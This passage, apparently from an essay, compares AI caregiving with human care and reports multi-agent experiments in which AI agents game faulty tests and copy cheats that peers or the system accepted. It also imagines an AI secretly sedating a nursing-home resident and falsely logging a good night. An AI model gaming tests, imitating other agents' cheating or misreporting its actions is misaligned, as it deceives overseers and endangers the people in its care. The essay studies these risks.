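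The agents seem to have treated the label as official permission. They may also have been learning how to cheat, as the nurse learns where the ward keeps its sedatives. Vaid found that 34% still cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case.

An honest warning in the team's chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label, but after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the warning. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't follow the crowd and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another experiment, a false proof method spread through a swarm of AI mathematicians. tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or complained, but they had no tools to stop the spread.

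Agents that join in bad behavior may also have been inclined to misbehave already. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case in which bad behavior spread through a message board and notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The cheating in Vaid's experiments had no victim, so an agent that games a faulty test might still refuse to deceive a widow. For care, the experiments mainly show that a model can behave better when tested alone than it would in a group. If several AI agents ran a nursing home, and one secretly sedated a resident and logged a successful night in the shared record, the others might copy it. The influence could also fade faster than a nurse's habits. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared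 with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the old one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Upbringing and power

A child spends years among bigger people who can comfort her, get angry or refuse to play, and she learns what it is like when someone else decides what is good for her. No language model has had that experience, although it has been trained on many accounts of it. Human upbringing doesn't guarantee restraint either, since some families learned from their neighbors to quiet babies with opium. A model trained on those families' reasons would also have been trained on coroners' reports of the deaths.

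A daughter caring for her confused father has power over one person, and her brother might visit and notice if she mistreats him. A widely used model talks with millions of people at once, and any fault in how it treats them affects them all. For now, most users can end the conversation and ask someone else, which the father can't do. They lose some of that protection if they come to rely on the model for company or advice, and nearly all of it if the model controls their medicine.

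Developers can correct every copy of a model, so a mistake in how it cares for people need not last for years. Nobody has that kind of control over a daughter caring for her parent. But developers can also change the model to suit whoever is paying. A nursing home could ask for an assistant that keeps residents docile, and the residents would have no say in how the developer trained it.
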